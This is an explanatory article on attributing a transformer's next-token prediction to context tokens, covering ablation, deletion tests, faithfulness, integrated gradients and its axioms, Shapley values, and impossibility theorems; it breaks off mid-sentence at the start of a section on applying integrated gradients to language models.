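# Integrated gradients and attention rollout as explanations of a transformer's output

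## What it means to attribute an output to its context

Input attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a model's output. In a language model, the parts are tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks), and the output is the token the model predicts next. Developers use the scores to find out why a model gave a wrong answer, or whether it relies on something it should ignore, such as the gender of a name. Researchers usually compare new methods with two older ones: integrated gradients (2017), which averages the model's derivatives over a series of inputs, and attention rollout (2020), which multiplies together the attention weights of successive layers.

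The prompt "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" should continue with "Alice", the name that occurs only once. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) takes this sentence from a standard test task, for which earlier work had traced the attention heads that the small model GPT-2 uses. The context has thirteen tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. "Alice", at position 1, is the obvious candidate for the token that produced the answer, since the answer is a copy of it. But the second "Bob", at position 9, also matters because it rules out "Bob" as the answer. If it were replaced with "Alice", the sensible continuation would be "Bob". The words "gave" and the final "to" matter as well, because they call for a recipient. An attribution method has to quantify these contributions using the model's own computation.

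### From tokens to logits

Today's language models are causal decoders: transformers in which each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give a notation that covers all the parts. The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding $x_i^0$, where $i$ is the position. Every layer $l$ then adds to that vector the outputs of several attention heads $h$ and of one feed-forward layer:

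$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \mathrm{Attn}_i^{l,h} + \mathrm{FFN}_i^{l}$$

The running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and writes to it by adding a vector. A write is one of these added vectors, and the embedding counts as the first. A write stays in the sum unless a later write cancels it.

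An attention head moves information between positions. From the stream at each position $j$ it computes three shorter vectors, by multiplying with three learned matrices: a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. To update position $i$, the head compares the query there with the keys at all positions up to $i$, turns the results into weights, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions. An output matrix $W_O$ brings the sum back to the width of the residual stream:

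$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \mathrm{Attn}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a key. The first formula is a softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1. For example, scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask, written out in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, and the exponential turns that into a weight of zero. The weight $a_{ij}$ sets only how much the head takes from position $j$. What the head takes, and whether that raises or lowers the chance of "Alice", depends on $v_j W_O$.

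The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. Many recent models use a gated version, which multiplies two projections of the stream entry by entry.

Attention heads and feed-forward layers both read a normalised copy of the stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. RMSNorm, the variant in newer models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The divisor depends on everything in the stream, so the effect of one write depends on the size of all the others. Ferrando and colleagues note that a common simplification is to treat the divisor as a constant, which makes normalisation a linear map plus a fixed offset.

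At the last position the model normalises the final stream and takes its dot product with one vector per vocabulary entry, the unembedding direction $u_w$. The result is the logit of token $w$, and a softmax over all the logits gives probabilities:

$$f_w = \tilde{x}_n^{L} \cdot u_w$$

with $n$ the last position, $L$ the last layer and the tilde marking normalisation. Since the stream is a sum, the logit splits (with the divisor taken as constant, and up to an offset) into one term for each write at the last position.

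That split gives credit to heads and feed-forward layers, and the hard part is converting it into credit for context tokens. "Alice" is at position 1, and the model makes its prediction at position 13. Only attention heads move information between positions, so information about the name must pass through them, possibly in several steps. A head in an early layer may write something about position 1 into the stream at position 9, where the token is "Bob", and a head in a later layer may read it there. In that case, the later head's attention to position 9 can't be attributed to "Bob" alone.

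### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

For one predicted token, an attribution method returns one score per context token, thirteen in the example. Some methods allow negative scores, which mark tokens that lowered the prediction. The user must also choose whether to explain the probability of "Alice", its logit, or its logit minus that of "Bob", and this choice affects the scores. For example, the words "gave a drink to" make any recipient more likely, so they may score high for the logit of "Alice" but close to zero for the difference between the two names' logits. Yin and Neubig proposed such contrasts in 2022. Ferrando and colleagues explain that the contrasts help because grammatical fit and suitable meaning both affect a prediction, and scores for a single predicted token are likely to mix the two.

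Even after we fix the quantity to explain, a token's score can measure three different things. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the token's embedding changed slightly, and the gradient $\partial f_w / \partial x_i^0$ measures it. Contribution is how much of the output came from the token in the forward pass that took place. The effect of removal is the difference between the output with the token and the output without it, $f_w(x) - f_w(x_{\setminus i})$.

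*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. A linear model, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, predicts capital after ten years from two investments. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an investor with a spare dollar should put it into the second. But if the investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first would contribute 105,000 dollars of the final 115,000 and the second only 10,000, which reverses the ranking. The literature often calls sensitivity scores "local" and contribution scores "global", and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) advises comparing the two kinds separately.

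In the money example, removing $x_1$ by setting it to zero lowers the capital by exactly its contribution, 105,000 dollars, because the model is linear. Removal and contribution can differ in a nonlinear model such as $f = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$. With both inputs at 1, this is a toy version of a context in which either of two tokens would have been enough. A small change to either input does not affect the output, so both sensitivities are zero. Removing either input also leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Since the two inputs play identical parts, the natural division of credit is one half each. Text often contains such redundancy, as when a name occurs twice or both the noun and the verb mark the plural.

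Ancona and colleagues consider five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and removing inputs one at a time. They prove that the scores of a set of inputs add up to the effect of removing that set, for sets of every size, only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot record how inputs interact.

In a trained model, too, a component's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Chen and colleagues measured contributions in GPT-2 and found that first-layer components received high credit on the name task. These components kept that credit on control prompts in which no name repeats, while heads that earlier interventions had shown to matter for the task lost much of theirs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first layer acts like a constant term, contributing to every prediction and therefore uninformative about any particular one. They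 conclude that a large contribution need not mean that the component was necessary. A large contribution from a token need not mean that the token was necessary either.

### Ablation and the deletion test

Ablation means removing or replacing a token or a component and measuring how the output changes. To measure the effect of removing one token, we run the model on the full context, run it again without that token, and subtract one output from the other. Doing this for every token in a context of $n$ tokens requires $n$ extra forward passes.

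There are several ways to make a token "missing". Deleting it shortens the text and shifts every later position. Another option is to keep the position and replace the embedding with zeros, an average, noise or another token's embedding. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the position but lets the token there take any value in the vocabulary, which removes only the information about which token it was. In the example prompt, deleting the second "Bob" leaves a sentence with no giver, while replacing it with "Alice" reverses the expected answer. Both are ablations of position 9, but they can give different numbers.

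Ablation also serves to grade other methods. A deletion test removes tokens in the order of their attribution scores and watches the probability of the predicted token. It runs in two directions. If the scores are good, removing the top-scored tokens should make the probability collapse, and keeping only the top-scored tokens should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, wrote the two directions as

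$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the original prediction, $x$ the full input and $r$ the top-scored part of it. High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency, despite its name. To avoid depending on a single cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues averaged over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens.

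*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) runs the same pair of tests on current models, calling them disruption and recovery, and replaces the removed embeddings with zero vectors. Its scores summarise the probability that remains, so low disruption and high recovery are good. Other work removes the lowest-scored tokens first, which amounts to the recovery test because the highest-scored tokens remain.

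A deletion score means little unless it is compared with the score of a random ordering. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jantsch and colleagues found that random orderings gave a disruption of 14.22 and a recovery of 22.78 on short factual sentences, but 84.44 and 85.93 on film reviews. A review repeats its verdict, so much of it can be deleted without changing the model's answer. On such data, even an excellent ranking has little room to improve on a random one in the disruption test. The test also scores every method on how well it predicts the effect of removing text, even if the method was designed to measure something else. The contexts left after deletion are also unlike the text the model was trained on.

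### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Showing the scores to a person and asking whether they make sense tests only plausibility, because someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. A method that highlights "Alice" in the example prompt looks right because the reader knows how to solve the puzzle, but the model may have solved it differently.

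An explanation can improve users' decisions without reflecting how the model produced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

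The two properties also diverge in measurements. DeYoung and colleagues scored the words of film reviews for a classifier built on BERT, an earlier transformer, and compared the scores with passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. Attention weights agreed with the annotators better than LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Attention scored 0.417 and LIME 0.280, while random scores gave 0.259. But LIME did better on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention, which means that removing the words attention picked out affected the classifier less. Their sufficiency scores were nearly the same.

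Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so every method will have counterexamples, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is on a given model, task or kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both the distinction and the graded view.

### Two ways to compute the scores

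Gradient methods treat the model as a function from the embeddings to one logit and differentiate it. They require no knowledge of heads or layers, and the derivative takes in the whole network, including the feed-forward layers. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is one of these methods. Attention methods such as rollout combine the attention weights $a_{ij}$ from each layer into one score per context token. They assume that the weight measures how much information passes from $j$ to $i$. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* still makes this assumption explicitly, describing each weight as the proportion of information that one token retrieves from another. Attention methods need little extra compute because the forward pass already produces the weights, whereas gradients require at least one backward pass, which *RIFT*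 (2026) cites as a drawback. However, plain attention weights leave out the value vectors, the feed-forward layers and the predicted token, so the weights at position 13 are the same whether one asks about "Alice" or "Bob".

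## Integrated gradients and the axioms behind it

A gradient does depend on the predicted token, but it describes the model only at the exact input. If the output has levelled off there, the gradient is zero, however much the input raised the output on the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates the problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

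$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. Moving from a baseline of 0 (the reference input that stands for "no information") to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. But the derivative at 2 is 0, so the input gets no credit when the gradient is used as its attribution. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, gives 2 × 0 = 0 as well.

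This is usually called saturation, and it affects probabilities too. The derivative of a softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. The closer the model's probability for "Alice" is to 1, the smaller the gradients of that probability tend to be.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

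$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain, $x_i$ is one entry of the input, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In a language model, $x$ holds every entry of every token embedding, $F$ can be the logit $f_w$, and a token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's entries. In the ReLU example, the points on the line are $2\alpha$. The slope of $F$ is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

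### Computing the scores

In practice a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points replaces the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output close to zero, such as a black image for an image classifier or all-zero embeddings for text.
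2. Build $m$ inputs by moving from the baseline to the actual input in $m$ equal steps.
3. Run the model forwards and backwards on each of them and record the gradient. The runs are independent, so they can share a batch.
4. Average the $m$ gradients entry by entry, and multiply each average by $x_i - x'_i$.
5. Add up all the scores and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$. If the two differ too much, increase $m$.

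An output close to zero is not enough to make an input a good baseline. Someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that a network's score for "elephant" is exactly zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000 because it was so nonlinear. In the ReLU example, using five steps means calculating the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at two of these points, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, which the check in step 5 shows is a fifth short of the output. With 25 steps the score is 0.96. The check catches only numerical error, because any set of scores with the right total would pass it, even a badly distributed one.

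### Why the scores add up

The check works because integrated gradients satisfies completeness: the scores sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. To prove it, let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the line, so that $g(0) = F(x')$ and $g(1) = F(x)$. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over $i$ of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative of $F$ at that point. The fundamental theorem of calculus equates the integral of $g'$ with $g(1) - g(0)$, and therefore

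$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

The original paper assumed only that $F$ is continuous and has derivatives almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak to guarantee that the scores add up to the change in output. Cantor's staircase rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the integral gives a score of 0 even though the output rises by 1. Their proof requires $F$ to be Lipschitz continuous (the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input) and differentiable at almost every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input.

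The condition on the line can fail in a very simple network. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The line runs along $x_1 = x_2$, where neither partial derivative exists, so the scores are undefined. A program would still return numbers, but they would depend on how the programmer wrote the maximum. Under the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0, the scores are 0 and 1 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, but 1 and 0 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$.

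Close to the ridge, the scores are defined but change abruptly from one side to the other. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ at (1, 0.99) and to $x_2$ at (0.99, 1). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that ReLU and max can cause such instability in general, and that a Lipschitz gradient rules it out. Networks built from smooth activation functions have no such ridges, though a sharply curved function can closely approximate one.

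### The axioms

Attribution scores are hard to verify, because an odd result can come from the model, from the altered inputs used in the test, or from the attribution method. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* therefore starts from properties that any method should have. In the table, $A_i(F)$ is the score a method gives entry $i$ for the function $F$, with the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$ held fixed.

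| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If only one entry differs from the baseline and the output differs too, that entry gets a non-zero score | $x_j = x'_j$ for all $j \neq i$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$ imply $A_i(F) \neq 0$ |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | An entry that never affects the output gets zero | $\partial F/\partial x_i = 0$ everywhere implies $A_i(F) = 0$ |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores | $F(z) = G(z)$ for all $z$ implies $A_i(F) = A_i(G)$ |
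| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores | $A_i(aF + bG) = a\,A_i(F) + b\,A_i(G)$ |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output | $\sum_i A_i(F) = F(x) - F(x')$ |
| Symmetry preservation | Interchangeable entries with equal values and equal baselines get equal scores | If swapping $z_i$ and $z_j$ never changes $F(z)$, and $x_i = x_j$, $x'_i = x'_j$, then $A_i(F) = A_j(F)$ |

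The plain gradient violates sensitivity (a), as the ReLU example showed. Integrated gradients satisfies all six axioms wherever the integral exists. It is linear because derivatives and integrals are linear, so the scores for the logit of "Alice" minus the logit of "Bob" are the scores for "Alice" minus the scores for "Bob". The same holds for the difference between two probabilities, but the scores for a probability cannot be computed from the scores for the logits, because the softmax is nonlinear.

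The original paper treated completeness as a stronger version of sensitivity (a), on the grounds that if only one entry changes, that entry must receive the whole difference. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this follows only if the unchanged entries score zero. They do for integrated gradients, since the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, but another complete method might give credit to an unchanged entry. A drawback of this factor is that, with a black baseline, the black pixels in a photograph of a blackbird all score zero, even if the network used them to recognise the bird.

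Implementation invariance needs an example, since it's less obvious how two different networks can be the same function. The original paper gives this pair:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The inner parts of the two networks differ when $x_1 < 1$, but the outer ReLU then returns 0 in both. Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, both output 0 until the halfway point, after which their gradients are 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Integrated gradients therefore returns 1.5 and −0.5 for each network. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLift, which use finite differences instead of derivatives to pass scores back through the layers, give different scores for the two networks.

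Whether violating implementation invariance counts against a method depends on what the user wants to know. Jacovi and Goldberg's notion of faithfulness concerns the process a model used to reach its output. Two networks can compute the same function by different processes, and a method that satisfies implementation invariance cannot distinguish them. Describing what particular attention heads did requires a method that uses the network's internals, and such a method will usually violate the axiom. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, add that the axiom has no content if one defines attribution as an operation on functions.

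### From cost sharing to the straight line

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero has the same formula as Aumann and Shapley's 1974 method, which economists use to split the cost of a joint project among its participants. Let $x_i$ be the amount that participant $i$ demands and $F(x)$ the total cost. The method raises all demands from zero in proportion and charges each participant the marginal cost of their own extra units along the way.

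Demands need not rise in step, however. Any path $\gamma(\alpha)$ from the baseline to the input gives a set of scores,

$$A_i^{\gamma}(F) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

and the proof of completeness goes through unchanged. Lerma and Lucas use $F = x_1 x_2$ to show how much the path matters. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), draw the path inside a unit square. The score of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it, so the total is always 1. A diagonal path gives 1/2 each. A path that first raises $x_1$ to 1 and only then raises $x_2$ has no area beneath it, so $x_2$ gets everything. Raising $x_1$ while $x_2$ was still zero had no effect on the product, and the whole gain came in the second stage.

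*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argued for the straight line in two steps. It first drew on Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing for the claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. It then offered a proof that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. Suppose $x_1$ runs ahead of $x_2$ on part of a path. One can construct a symmetric function that behaves like a product on that part and stays constant elsewhere. By the area argument, $x_2$ then gets the larger score even though the two inputs play identical roles, which violates the symmetry axiom.

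### Shapley values

The words "single path" matter, because averages over several paths can also preserve symmetry. The best-known example is the Shapley value, which comes from the same economic literature. It switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages over all possible orders. Grouping the orders by the set $T$ of inputs that have already switched gives

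$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\Big[F(x_{T \cup \{i\}}) - F(x_T)\Big]$$

where $x_T$ takes the inputs in $T$ from $x$ and the rest from the baseline, and $n$ is the number of inputs. The original paper calls this the Shapley–Shubik method.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can give different attributions for the same function. For example, let $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line between them, the points are $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$ and the minimum is always $x_1$. The partial derivatives are therefore 1 and 0, and integrated gradients gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can switch from their baseline values to their final ones. In either order, the minimum stays at 0 until the second input switches, so that input gets the full 1, and the average is 1/2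 for each.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict the effect of removing an input. Setting $x_2$ to zero destroys the output, yet integrated gradients gave $x_2$ a score of zero. That score reflects the fact that $x_1$ was the limiting input at every point of the line. A deletion test that removed only the top-scored input would not reveal that the output also depends on $x_2$, since removing $x_1$ destroys the output too.

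The two methods can agree when inputs are redundant. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1), where either input alone would have been enough, the Shapley value and integrated gradients both give each input 1/2. At (1, 3) they differ again. The Shapley value still gives 1/2 each, because whichever input switches first takes all the credit. Integrated gradients gives 1/4 and 3/4, in proportion to the inputs, because the sum reaches 1 a quarter of the way along the straight line.

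The main practical argument against exact Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. The thirteen-token prompt about Alice and Bob has $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ subsets of tokens. It is still feasible to evaluate them all, but every additional token doubles the number. SHAP, a widely used software package, is built around approximations to the exact values.

SHAP also requires a choice that integrated gradients avoids by fixing one baseline. It replaces missing inputs with an average, taken either over all data or only over data that agree with the inputs still present. Janzing and colleagues show that the second option can give credit to an input the function ignores. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and suppose that in the data the two inputs are always equal and each is 0 half of the time and 1 otherwise. At the input (1, 1), knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so $x_2$ gets a Shapley value of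 1/4. Averaging over all data gives $x_2$ zero, as sensitivity (b) requires. Janzing and colleagues defend this version on causal grounds, arguing that an attribution should measure what happens when someone sets an input of the algorithm, whatever that input correlates with in the world. The distinction is also relevant to text, where words strongly predict one another.

### Where the uniqueness proof breaks

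Both steps of the original uniqueness argument have gaps. Lundstrom and colleagues found the first in the assumptions of Friedman's theorem, which is about cost sharing. The theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost, that the cost function is smooth, and that nobody pays a negative share. The theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks because a network's output can fall when an input rises, the network may not be smooth, and attribution scores can be negative.

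Their counterexample again uses $F = x_1 x_2$, now with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and back down to (1, 0). The product stays at 0 on the first leg, rises to 1 as $x_1$ increases on the second, and returns to 0 as $x_2$ decreases on the third. So $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores −1, which add up to the correct total of 0, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But $x_2$ has the same value in the baseline and the input, so no path that moves each input in only one direction, and no average of such paths, could give it a nonzero score. The four axioms therefore allow methods that the theorem was supposed to rule out. If paths that double back also count as path methods, the claim becomes an open conjecture.

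Lundstrom and colleagues fix the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls when any input moves from its baseline value towards its actual value. Together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b), this axiom singles out the averages of one-directional path methods, at least for smooth networks. The proof reduces the problem to the economic one by adding a linear function to the network. A smooth function has bounded slopes on a bounded region, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity lets the linear function's contribution be subtracted. The result extends to ReLU networks if almost no part of the paths lies on the kinks.

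The second gap is in the symmetry step. Lerma and Lucas observe that symmetry preservation constrains a method only when two entries have equal values and equal baselines. A method can follow the straight line in those cases, use a bent path in all others, and still satisfy the axiom. Two entries of a trained embedding are almost never equal, so for real text the axiom barely constrains the path. Lerma and Lucas regard their bent paths as artificial and see no reason to prefer them.

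Affine scale invariance closes this gap. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain it with temperatures. If someone converts an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match, the scores should stay the same. Every path must therefore be a stretched copy of one path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1). On that path, all entries have equal values and equal baselines, so symmetry preservation applies to every pair, and the path must be the diagonal. Stretching the diagonal always gives a straight line, so among methods that use a single one-directional path, only integrated gradients satisfies both axioms.

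Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give three characterisations that don't assume a single path in advance, each using an axiom that the Shapley value fails. One uses proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. The 1/4 and 3/4 above satisfy this, unlike the equal halves. This characterisation also requires linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. Another uses symmetric monotonicity, which requires that if one input has a steeper slope than another throughout the region, it gets at least as high a score per unit of change.

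The third characterization starts from how a method treats simple products. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ at (2, 2) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients divides the output between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 100 to 1, following the exponents, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Integrated gradients is the only method that treats products this way and whose scores behave continuously as polynomials approximate a smooth function.

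So integrated gradients is still uniquely determined, but now by axioms that a user might well reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more sensible for dividing returns among investors than for explaining a network, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best. The results also don't determine which baseline to use.

### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

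Satisfying the axioms does not guarantee that the scores answer a user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that for complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, using the scores to infer how the model behaves near the input can be no better than random guessing. This applies to inferring whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly, or whether it responds to the feature at all.

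An integrated gradients score does not determine how a model responds to small changes near the input. Suppose a model has a single input, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 1, and consider three piecewise linear models. Model A is $F(x) = x$. Model B climbs to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$ and then falls with slope −1, reaching 1 at the input. Model C climbs to 1 at $x = 0.8$ and stays there. All three go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness gives each a score of 1. But between $x = 0.8$ and the input, A rises, B falls and C is flat. A score of zero does not rule out a strong response either. A model that falls to −0.2 at $x = 0.8$ and then climbs back to 0 at the input scores zero, although its slope over that last stretch is 1.

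The formal version treats the user as someone who sees the scores and must choose between two hypotheses about the model's local behaviour, such as "rises" and "falls". Let $s_0$ be the worst-case probability of a correct choice among models where the first hypothesis holds, and $s_1$ the same for the second. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores,

$$s_0 + s_1 \leq 1$$

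A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no rule beats random guessing across all the models in the class.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about or, if it is a distribution of inputs, put some weight outside it. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour further away, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. When there are several inputs, linearity makes it enough to consider models that depend on only one of them, and the single-input argument applies to those models. The theorem fails for linear models because their scores do reveal the slopes.

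Model C has the same shape as the saturated ReLU network at the beginning of this section. Integrated gradients gives that network's input a score of 1 because the input raised the output from its baseline value. A user who asks whether a small change to the input would matter needs the answer 0, which the plain gradient gives. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient answers such questions perfectly if the neighbourhood is small enough. Saturation makes the gradient a poor measure of contribution, while the theorem shows that contribution scores can be a poor measure of sensitivity.

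A worst-case theorem does not show whether trained networks are as unhelpful as the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a certain range of baselines, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of cases even for the simple polynomials $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they checked whether the scores could predict two things: whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output depended noticeably on the feature.

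Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method worked on images. A baseline of all zeros generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum. The experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice, but the networks were small and none processed text, so the results don't establish how often integrated gradients gives a misleading explanation of a language model.

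The theorem also doesn't cover what would happen if a token took its baseline value, which users of language models often ask. The baseline then lies inside the region of interest, so the first assumption fails. If a model only adds up separate effects of its inputs, a complete and linear score answers this question exactly. If the inputs interact, it may not. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, $x_2$ scored zero even though setting it to its baseline removed the entire output.

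Other negative results concern correlated inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents an impossibility proof for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead of single features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features vary together. Integrated gradients also gives non-zero scores to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes this, but the criticism has less force when the goal is to explain the model's output. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal plus noise, $x_2$ is the same noise, and the model computes $x_1 - x_2$. The model uses $x_2$, so the score for $x_2$ should not be zero. That score would mislead only someone who wanted to learn about the signal's causes in the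 world.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state their question precisely and test it directly on the model. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, they can vary the feature at random within the range of interest and check whether the output changes. If there is a limit to how fast the output can change, the chance of missing a real effect shrinks geometrically with the number of trials. In their example, where ten features may change by 5 per cent, detecting a change of more than 1 per cent in the output takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for a success rate above 90 per cent, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

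A narrower question, such as whether GPT-2 would still answer "Alice" if the second "Bob" became "Alice", takes far less compute to answer. It needs only one more forward pass, with no baseline or axioms. Attribution scores are more useful when there are too many possible changes to try, because they help choose which ones to test without much compute.

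## Integrated gradients on language models

A program can halve the brightness of a pixel, but there is no half of the word "Alice". Since integrated gradients needs inputs that vary continuously, on text it works with the embeddings. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $b_i$ its baseline, the token's score is

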